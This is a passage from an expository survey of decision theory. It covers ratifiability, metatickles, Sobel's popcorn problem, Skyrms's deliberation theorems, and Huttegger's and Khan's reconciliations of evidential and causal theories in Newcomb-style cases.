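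Defenders of the evidential theory have tried to exclude linked slips. They face the same difficulty as Jeffrey. Even if self-knowledge makes an agent's choice uninformative about the other prisoner, a slip can bring the correlation back. In *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1988) sets out the condition they need, which he calls symmetric fallibility. If the other prisoner confesses, the agent must consider himself as likely to choose silence and slip into confessing as to choose to confess and slip into silence. In van Fraassen's variant, the slip into confessing is more probable.

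Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober argued in 1986 that a rational agent should regard the direction of any slip as random. In their view, an agent who thinks that his action will match the other prisoner's however he deliberates should not think that standards of rational decision apply to his problem. They added that when linked slips only partly determine the action, the evidential theory goes wrong only to the extent that those standards do not apply. Armendt replies that slips can be linked without making any action inevitable, and that deliberation still has a purpose in such cases. Even if the standards applied by degrees, the evidential theory would still fail in problems to which they apply to a considerable degree. This reply seems right, at least for slips as rare as those in the Newcomb illustration, because an agent who carries out 99% of his choices has good reason to deliberate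 about them.

Jeffrey later questioned the puzzle itself. In *Decision*, he argues that Newcomb problems supply too much information to be decision problems. Let A be taking one box and B the million's being there. If the agent has fixed values for P(B | A), P(B | not A) and P(A | B), the odds on his taking one box are also fixed:

P(A) / P(not A) = [P(A | B) × P(B | not A)] / [(1 − P(A | B)) × P(B | A)].

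If P(B | A) and P(A | B) are both 0.99 and P(B | not A) is 0.01, the odds between A and not A are even. But as someone makes up his mind, the probability of one of his options should rise towards 1. If the odds cannot move, he is in no position to decide.

The usual version of the puzzle gives only the predictor's reliability with each kind of chooser, which fixes P(B | A) and P(B | not A) and leaves the third figure free. Jeffrey would not accept this as a way out. He held that an agent who keeps those two figures constant while the probability of A changes is treating A as promoting B, and in Newcomb's problem the agent knows that taking one box does not promote the million. A causal theorist can reject that account of causal judgment and say that the agent knows the boxes are already filled, however his probabilities change.

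### Travelers who think alike

Even when the choice screens off the action completely, ratifiability and causal expected utility can disagree. Rabinowicz imagines two travelers, X and Y, who want to meet but cannot communicate. Each is at a fork and can go left, straight ahead or right. They will meet if both go straight ahead, which means paying a heavy toll, or if one goes left and the other right. The left road is more comfortable than the right. X's utilities are:

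| | Y goes left | Y goes straight | Y goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X goes left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| X goes straight | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| X goes right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X and Y are psychological twins who have nearly always made the same choice, usually left. X therefore thinks that Y will probably go left. He also thinks, with a probability above 0.8, that Y will go whichever way X finally chooses.

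Suppose X's present probability that Y will go left is 0.7. Going right then has a causal expected utility of 0.7, while going left has at most 0.4 and going straight less than 0, so X should go right. But if he supposes that he has chosen to go right, he expects Y to go right as well and would rather go left. If he supposes that he has chosen to go left, he would rather go right. Only going straight is ratifiable, because if he supposes that he has chosen it, going straight is worth more than 0.3, going left less than 0.3 and going right less than 0.2.

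The causal theory uses the probabilities X has before choosing, while Jeffrey's test uses those he would have after a hypothetical choice, so the two disagree even though X's choice has no effect on Y. A ratificationist can object that X will regret going right as soon as he has chosen it. Armendt, discussing a different example, denies that this matters, because a ratifiable choice is one the agent would remain happy with, and that is pleasant but does not make the choice correct. Regret is a weak reason for X to pay the toll, since he now thinks Y has probably gone left and knows his own choice will not change that.

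### Ratifiability when the options are choices

Jeffrey ranked actions on the supposition of a choice, whereas Sobel's 1983 argument treats choices themselves as the options. Jeffrey's test does not apply to choices unchanged. A final choice of one box excludes a final choice of both, and a stroke or drug cannot separate a choice from itself as it can separate a choice from an action. Probabilities conditional on finally choosing one box and also finally choosing both are therefore undefined. A causal version of the test avoids the problem because the only probabilities it needs are those of the states given the supposed choice. The agent then works out what each alternative would bring about in those states.

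In *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz connects this version of ratifiability with the view that options are choices. He cites Sobel's 1983 essay, along with work by Paul Weirich and Hedden, for the claim that agents should evaluate their decisions. The connection is his own, and he does not attribute any conclusion about ratifiability or Newcomb's problem to the essay. In *Taking Chances*, Sobel placed the essay in the part on causal decision theory, after the part on Newcomb's problem and other difficulties for the evidential theory. Sobel's criticisms of Jeffrey's test come from the 1986 paper.

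Schwarz starts from a case in which no ordinary action is ratifiable. An agent may open a black box or a white one, and an almost perfect predictor has filled them as follows:

| | Prediction: black | Prediction: white |
|---|---|---|
| Open the black box | $2 | $1,000 |
| Open the white box | $1,000,000 | $1 |

Whichever of white and black the agent supposes he has chosen, the other looks better, so the test gives him no guidance. Jeffrey had guessed that only an agent with irrational beliefs or preferences could be in this position, but Rabinowicz finds no reason to believe this, and nothing seems wrong with this agent.

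The problem gets worse if the agent can also open neither box and receive one cent, and the predictor leaves both boxes empty if it foresees this choice. Opening neither is then the only ratifiable action, although opening either box would bring at least a dollar. Schwarz credits Skyrms with this kind of objection.

If the options are mental states, however, Schwarz thinks it natural to include states of indecision among them. An agent could remain undecided between the black and white boxes, with some probability of opening each. If he gives each prediction the same probability as the corresponding action, the two boxes are equally good when he is about 99.9% likely to open the white one. Each then has an expected value of about $999, so he has no reason to shift toward either box, and his state of indecision is ratifiable. Supposing he is in that state, it also has a higher expected utility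 than opening neither box.

Schwarz regards this result as a further reason to identify options with decisions and states of indecision, but he is not entirely convinced. He asks what the agent should do if someone severely punishes indecision, or if the agent dislikes leaving things open.

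## Eells's account of deliberation and Sobel's counterexample, 1984 to the present

To apply Jeffrey's test, an agent has to suppose a choice he has not yet made. Ellery Eells thought this was unnecessary. In his view, Jeffrey's original formula already recommends taking both boxes to an agent who knows his own beliefs and desires, and it goes wrong only when people without this knowledge apply it.

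### How self-knowledge removes the news

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces the idea with an imaginary tickle. Suppose the agent feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the million is in the opaque box. Once he has noticed whether he feels it, his choice gives him no further evidence about the box's contents.

Nobody has such a tickle, but Eells argued in 1981 and 1982 that every rational agent has something that serves the same purpose. Something about the agent must have allowed the predictor to forecast his action. Eells assumed that this common cause of the forecast and the action can influence what a rational agent does only by giving him certain beliefs and desires. An agent who knows what he believes and wants therefore already has the information that his action would have given him. The literature calls this self-knowledge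 a metatickle.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts the argument in symbols. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, C the common cause and A an action. Since C affects the action only through T,

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not C).

An agent who knows T gives it probability 1, so for him A is independent of C. Independence is symmetric, so C is also independent of A, as is the million. Jeffrey's formula then favors taking both boxes, as the causal formula does. Eells had assumed that the common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, which means roughly that the forecast and the action are independent once one knows whether the cause is present. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober defended the evidential theory without this assumption, relying instead on assumptions about rational deliberation.

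Lewis objected that some people cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act, and that we can still ask what it would be rational for them to do. Huttegger replies that causal theory is demanding too, because it requires agents to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis, and that a fair comparison considers each theory as applied by someone able to use it. That is a reasonable way to compare the theories, but it does not help a person who cannot tell how strong his desires are and wants to know which formula to use.

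Paul Horwich's objection applies even to agents who know their beliefs and desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, such an agent may not know how those beliefs and desires produce her choice, and may doubt that she maximizes expected utility at all. If the predictor knows which rule she follows and she doesn't, taking one box is still evidence about her rule, and so about the prediction.

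### Deliberation with feedback

In 1984 Eells tried to meet this objection by describing how an agent comes to know himself. The agent calculates the desirability of each option and inclines tentatively towards one. He then treats this inclination as new information, recalculates, and adjusts his inclination. He repeats these steps until his desirabilities, probabilities and inclinations stop changing. An agent who observes this process can learn how his beliefs and desires move him, which Horwich's agent did not know.

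In Newcomb's problem, the agent initially calculates an expected value of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so he inclines towards one box. He takes this inclination as a sign that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, and becomes more confident that the million is there. But the more he knows about his inclination, the less further evidence his action can provide about the prediction. The probability of the million given that he takes both boxes therefore approaches its probability given that he takes one. Once these probabilities differ by less than 0.001, the extra $1,000 makes the expected value of taking both boxes higher, and he begins to incline towards both.

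Brian Skyrms had pointed out in 1982 that deliberation of this kind can get stuck. Suppose that the two probabilities become equal only as the agent becomes certain of his choice. Let q be his probability of taking both boxes, and say the difference between the two probabilities is 3.92 × q × (1 − q). The difference is then 0.98 when he is evenly undecided and zero when he is certain. It equals 0.001 when q is about 0.00026. Taking both boxes looks better if q is any lower, so q rises, and taking one box looks better if q is somewhat higher, so q falls. He ends up about 99.97% sure of taking one box, though, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". To end up taking both boxes, he would have to start out more than 99.97% sure of taking them.

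Eells replied that agents also feel some urgency to act, which makes them avoid indecision late in deliberation, and he argued that they would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that a tendency to rush or procrastinate is not part of an agent's preferences, so a theory that relies on it is no longer the evidential theory. He also doubts that urgency favors two boxes over one. This doubt seems more damaging, since someone in a hurry who is 99.97% sure of taking one box will most naturally take it.

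### The popcorn problem

In 1986 Sobel was willing to grant that deliberation as Eells describes it makes an agent's actions independent of whatever they do not cause, but he denied that the agent must then act rationally. If the probability of the million is the same for both options, taking both boxes has the higher expected utility whatever that probability is, because it is the dominant option. When no option is dominant, which one has the highest expected utility depends on the probability, and deliberation can change that probability.

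His example is a man at the cinema who badly wants popcorn but has decided not to go for any, because he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. The man is also nearly sure that this cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice consciously, when, and only when, there is popcorn for sale. He thinks he is so suggestible that he will change his mind and go if and only if the signal influences him.

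Sobel describes the outcomes only in words. The utilities in brackets are illustrative.

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | very good (10) | very bad (−10) |
| Stay | bad (−2) | so-so (0) |

He likewise gives the probabilities only as nearly 1 or nearly 0. The figures in brackets are illustrative and are based on the assumption that the man thinks he has a 1% chance of going.

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
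|---|---|---|
| Before he knows what he will do | nearly 0 (0.02) | nearly 1 (0.98) |
| Given that he goes | nearly 1 (0.95) | nearly 0 (0.05) |
| Given that he stays | nearly 0 (0.01) | nearly 1 (0.99) |

The evidential expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 for going and −0.02 for staying. The causal calculation uses the top row for both options, which gives 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 10 = −9.6 for going and −0.04 for staying. So the evidential theory recommends going and the causal theory recommends staying.

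Repeating the evidential calculation makes matters worse. Since going looks better, the man becomes more confident that he will go, and therefore more confident that there is popcorn. His probability for popcorn is 0.48 when he thinks he has an even chance of going, and 0.94 when he is 99% sure of going. If his actions also cease to be evidence, as Eells claimed, he ends up nearly sure that there is popcorn whether he goes or not. Both formulas then recommend going, even though he began nearly sure that there was no popcorn to buy and has done nothing since but calculate.

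One could object that an inclination that comes from arithmetic is no evidence of a signal on the screen. The objection has some force against the story as told, but Sobel suggests another basis for the same probabilities, in which the manager is a reliable predictor who stocks popcorn if he expects the man to buy it. Such a manager could have foreseen the arithmetic, so the inclination is evidence that there is popcorn. This makes it less obvious that the man should stay, since people who follow the evidential calculation will usually find popcorn. A causal theorist can answer, as in Newcomb's problem, that going does not put popcorn in the lobby. But the man's probabilities change as he deliberates, and the causal theory itself recommends going if he uses the ones he has at the end.

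Eells, in *The Popcorn Problem*, replied in 1989 that the case is not a genuine counterexample to the evidential theory or to his account of deliberation. He had also argued that causal theorists need to attend to deliberation themselves. Armendt discusses a simplified version of his example, in which an almost perfect predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose C:

| | C forecast | C not forecast |
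|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Causal expected utility favors B if the agent's initial probability for a forecast of C is below one third, C if it is between one third and one half, and A if it is above one half. Only B is ratifiable, and Eells considered it the right choice in every case. Armendt accepts the causal recommendations. He says an agent who learns something from deliberating should use it by putting the new probabilities into the causal formula, and he sees no reason to think that all plausible deliberation would lead to B.

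Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, argued that even ideal evidential and causal maximizers would act differently in some problems without a dominant option, and would hope for different things in some problems about other people's actions or about no action at all. Suppose you are watching a friend choose between the boxes. Your knowledge of your own mind does not tell you what the predictor saw in your friend's. You will hope your friend takes one box if you value good news, but both if you think about what the action brings about. Sobel thought these hopes were relevant because a good theory of rational choice should fit smoothly with a theory of what it is rational to want.

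### What a slip would reveal

Sobel also used the popcorn case against Jeffrey's test, which compares actions on the supposition of a final choice. If the man has finally chosen to go, only something like a stroke is likely to stop him, and a stroke has nothing to do with popcorn. If he has finally chosen to stay, the news that he is going anyway suggests that the signal has influenced him, and so that there is popcorn after all. With the same illustrative numbers, the desirabilities are:

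| Supposed final choice | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 9 | −1.9 |
| Stay | 9 | −0.02 |

Going is ratifiable and staying is not, although the man is nearly sure that there is no popcorn.

Going is ratifiable whatever a slip into staying would indicate, because staying is never better than so-so and a choice to go makes popcorn nearly certain. Staying, however, is unratifiable only if a slip into going would raise the probability of popcorn to about one half or more. If the slip were a mere accident, popcorn would keep its probability of 0.01, going would be worth −9.8, and staying would be ratifiable too, so Jeffrey's test would permit both actions.

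Since the choice is final, the signal cannot cause the slip by changing the man's mind. Sobel supposes instead that the man walks to the lobby intentionally, knowing what he is doing, but without having chosen to. Sobel holds that a choice comes before every deliberate action but not before every intentional one. Someone who thinks that all intentional actions carry out a choice will say that the man must have made a new choice, and will reject the example as described. If this objection is right, staying no longer fails the test, but going still passes it.

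### Supposing the action instead

Skyrms gave a definition of ratifiability in 1990 that does not mention a prior choice. Let the states K be the possible ways things might stand outside the agent's influence. The causal expected utility of an action B, on the supposition that the agent does A, is

U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × V(B & K),

where V is the value of doing B in state K. An action A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B.

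In Newcomb's problem, this gives the same figures as Jeffrey's test with independent slips, so two-boxing passes and one-boxing fails. The agent never has to consider choosing one thing and doing another, so van Fraassen's linked slips cannot change the result.

But to use this definition, one must first decide which states the agent can't influence, and Jeffrey had wanted to avoid such causal judgments. As Skyrms notes, someone who has already made that judgment can more simply maximize causal expected utility. The definition also doesn't settle the popcorn case, because both actions are ratifiable. Supposing that the man goes, going is worth 9 and staying is worth −1.9. Supposing that he stays, staying is worth −0.02 and going is worth −9.8.

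Skyrms proved that an action has the highest causal expected utility at the moment the agent becomes certain of doing it, provided that the action was ratifiable for some time right up to that moment and that the probabilities of the states given the actions changed continuously. The popcorn case shows how limited this guarantee is, because a man who has argued himself into expecting popcorn meets the standard by going.

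Rabinowicz calls this kind of ratifiability "stability". Sobel discussed it in another paper, "Maximization, Stability of Decision and Actions in Accordance with Reason", which Skyrms listed as forthcoming in 1990 and which became chapter 11 of *Taking Chances*.

A second theorem in Skyrms bears directly on Eells's hope that the two kinds of expected utility would come to agree. It shows that no coherent process of deliberation that changes the relevant probabilities continuously makes the two converge from every coherent starting point. Deliberation is coherent if nobody could exploit the agent with a set of bets that he considers fair but is bound to lose overall.

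The proof uses the Nice Demon, who has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform and has arranged a reward for that act. The agent is certain that the prediction is correct. He initially assigns probability 0.9 to Act 1 with its matching prediction and 0.1 to Act 2 with its matching prediction.

| | Act 1 predicted | Act 2 predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Act 2 | 0 | 2 |

The evidential expected utilities are 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. The causal expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so Act 2 is rational under evidential decision theory and Act 1 is rational under causal decision theory.

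Deliberation cannot weaken the correlation here. The agent assigns a probability of zero to a mismatch between act and prediction. If that probability were going to rise, a bettor could get a bet on a mismatch from him for nothing and sell it back later at a profit. The evidential figures therefore stay at 1 and 2. The causal figures are 1 and 0 if he ends up certain of Act 1, and 0 and 2 if he ends up certain of Act 2, so neither pair matches the evidential figures.

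The theorem concerns the values of the acts and does not show that the two theories must recommend different acts at the end of deliberation. Both formulas rank Act 2 first for an agent who finishes on it. But an agent who follows the causal formula from the start will choose Act 1, and further deliberation will only make him surer of it, so where an agent finishes depends on which formula he follows. The proof requires that the agent consider the demon infallible. Mismatches have some probability in the popcorn case, so the argument from bets does not apply there. Skyrms also allows the reply that an ideally rational agent would not begin with the probabilities in the example.

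Skyrms showed that if an agent knows she will maximize causal expected utility, and knows which act she will choose whatever she learns before deciding, then she is already sure that she will do something ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, she must therefore already be certain that she will take both boxes, so the formulas cannot conflict. They still conflict in cases like the Nice Demon. This supports Sobel's view that the dominance of two-boxing is incidental to the dispute, and that philosophers would probably never have tried the metatickle defense if cases without a dominant option had been better known.

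### Huttegger's reconciliation and its limits

Huttegger returns to Newcomb's problem and rejects the assumption that had caused the deadlock, that an agent's actions stop being evidence only as he becomes certain of what he will do. In Huttegger's model, two separate processes run at the same time. The agent inclines towards whichever option currently has the higher desirability. As he learns about his own attitudes, the probabilities of the million given each action converge until they are equal, and then stay equal.

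Suppose the agent's probability of getting the million starts at 0.9 if he takes one box and 0.1 if he takes both. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, so he may lean towards one box at first. The options tie when the difference between the probabilities has shrunk to 0.001. Skyrms's agent would stop deliberating there, but Huttegger's agent still has something to learn, because his action is still evidence of whether the million is there. As he learns more, the difference shrinks further, taking both boxes becomes the better option, and he becomes certain of taking them. The value at which the probabilities meet affects only his expected winnings, which are $501,000 if they meet at 0.5 and $1,000 if they meet at zero.

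Huttegger does not claim that they always meet. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how he decides than he can discover by deliberating. Some correlation then survives, and he may end up taking one box. Huttegger says that an agent acts with integrity if his choice depends only on his beliefs, desires and a decision rule he accepts, and he considers this the natural setting for decision theory. With the usual stakes, the agent will take both boxes only if the two probabilities come within 0.001 of each other, though they need not be equal. The usual story allows a predictor whose extra knowledge keeps them further apart, so the reconciliation covers only some versions of the problem.

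Huttegger adds that a causal theorist who suspects such hidden influences may take both boxes for the wrong reasons, since he no longer believes that his own reasons fully determine his choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel had earlier made a similar complaint about the evidential theory in *Taking Chances*, arguing that even when it gives the right recommendation, it does not do so for the right reasons.

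Khan tests Huttegger's method on a problem without a dominant option. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death is very good at predicting where she will be. Survival is worth 10, and fleeing subtracts 1 from the outcome's value.

| | Death waits in Aleppo | Death waits in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 10 | 0 |
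| Tereza flees | −1 | 9 |

She has two probabilities that Death is in Aleppo, one given that she stays and one given that she flees. If they meet above 0.45, staying is better, and if they meet below 0.45, fleeing is better. Khan thinks it most plausible that they meet halfway. If they start at 0.01 given that she stays and 0.99 given that she flees, they meet at 0.5, and she becomes certain of staying. If they start at 0.01 and 0.79, they meet at 0.4, and she becomes certain of fleeing.

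A causal theorist who deliberates in a similar way ends up with a probability of fleeing slightly below one half. An evidential theorist would reach the same figure only if the two processes in Huttegger's model ran at exactly the right relative speeds and the probabilities did not take the direct route to the halfway point. The only exception is an agent who starts with that figure and never moves from it. Khan concludes that reconciling the two theories in this way looks forced.

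The same difficulty arises in the popcorn case. With the illustrative utilities, if popcorn is equally probable whether the man goes or stays, going is better when that probability is above about 0.45. His probabilities for popcorn start at 0.95 if he goes and 0.01 if he stays. If they meet halfway, at 0.48, he goes to the lobby, but if they meet at 0.02, the probability he gave to popcorn before deliberating, he stays in his seat.
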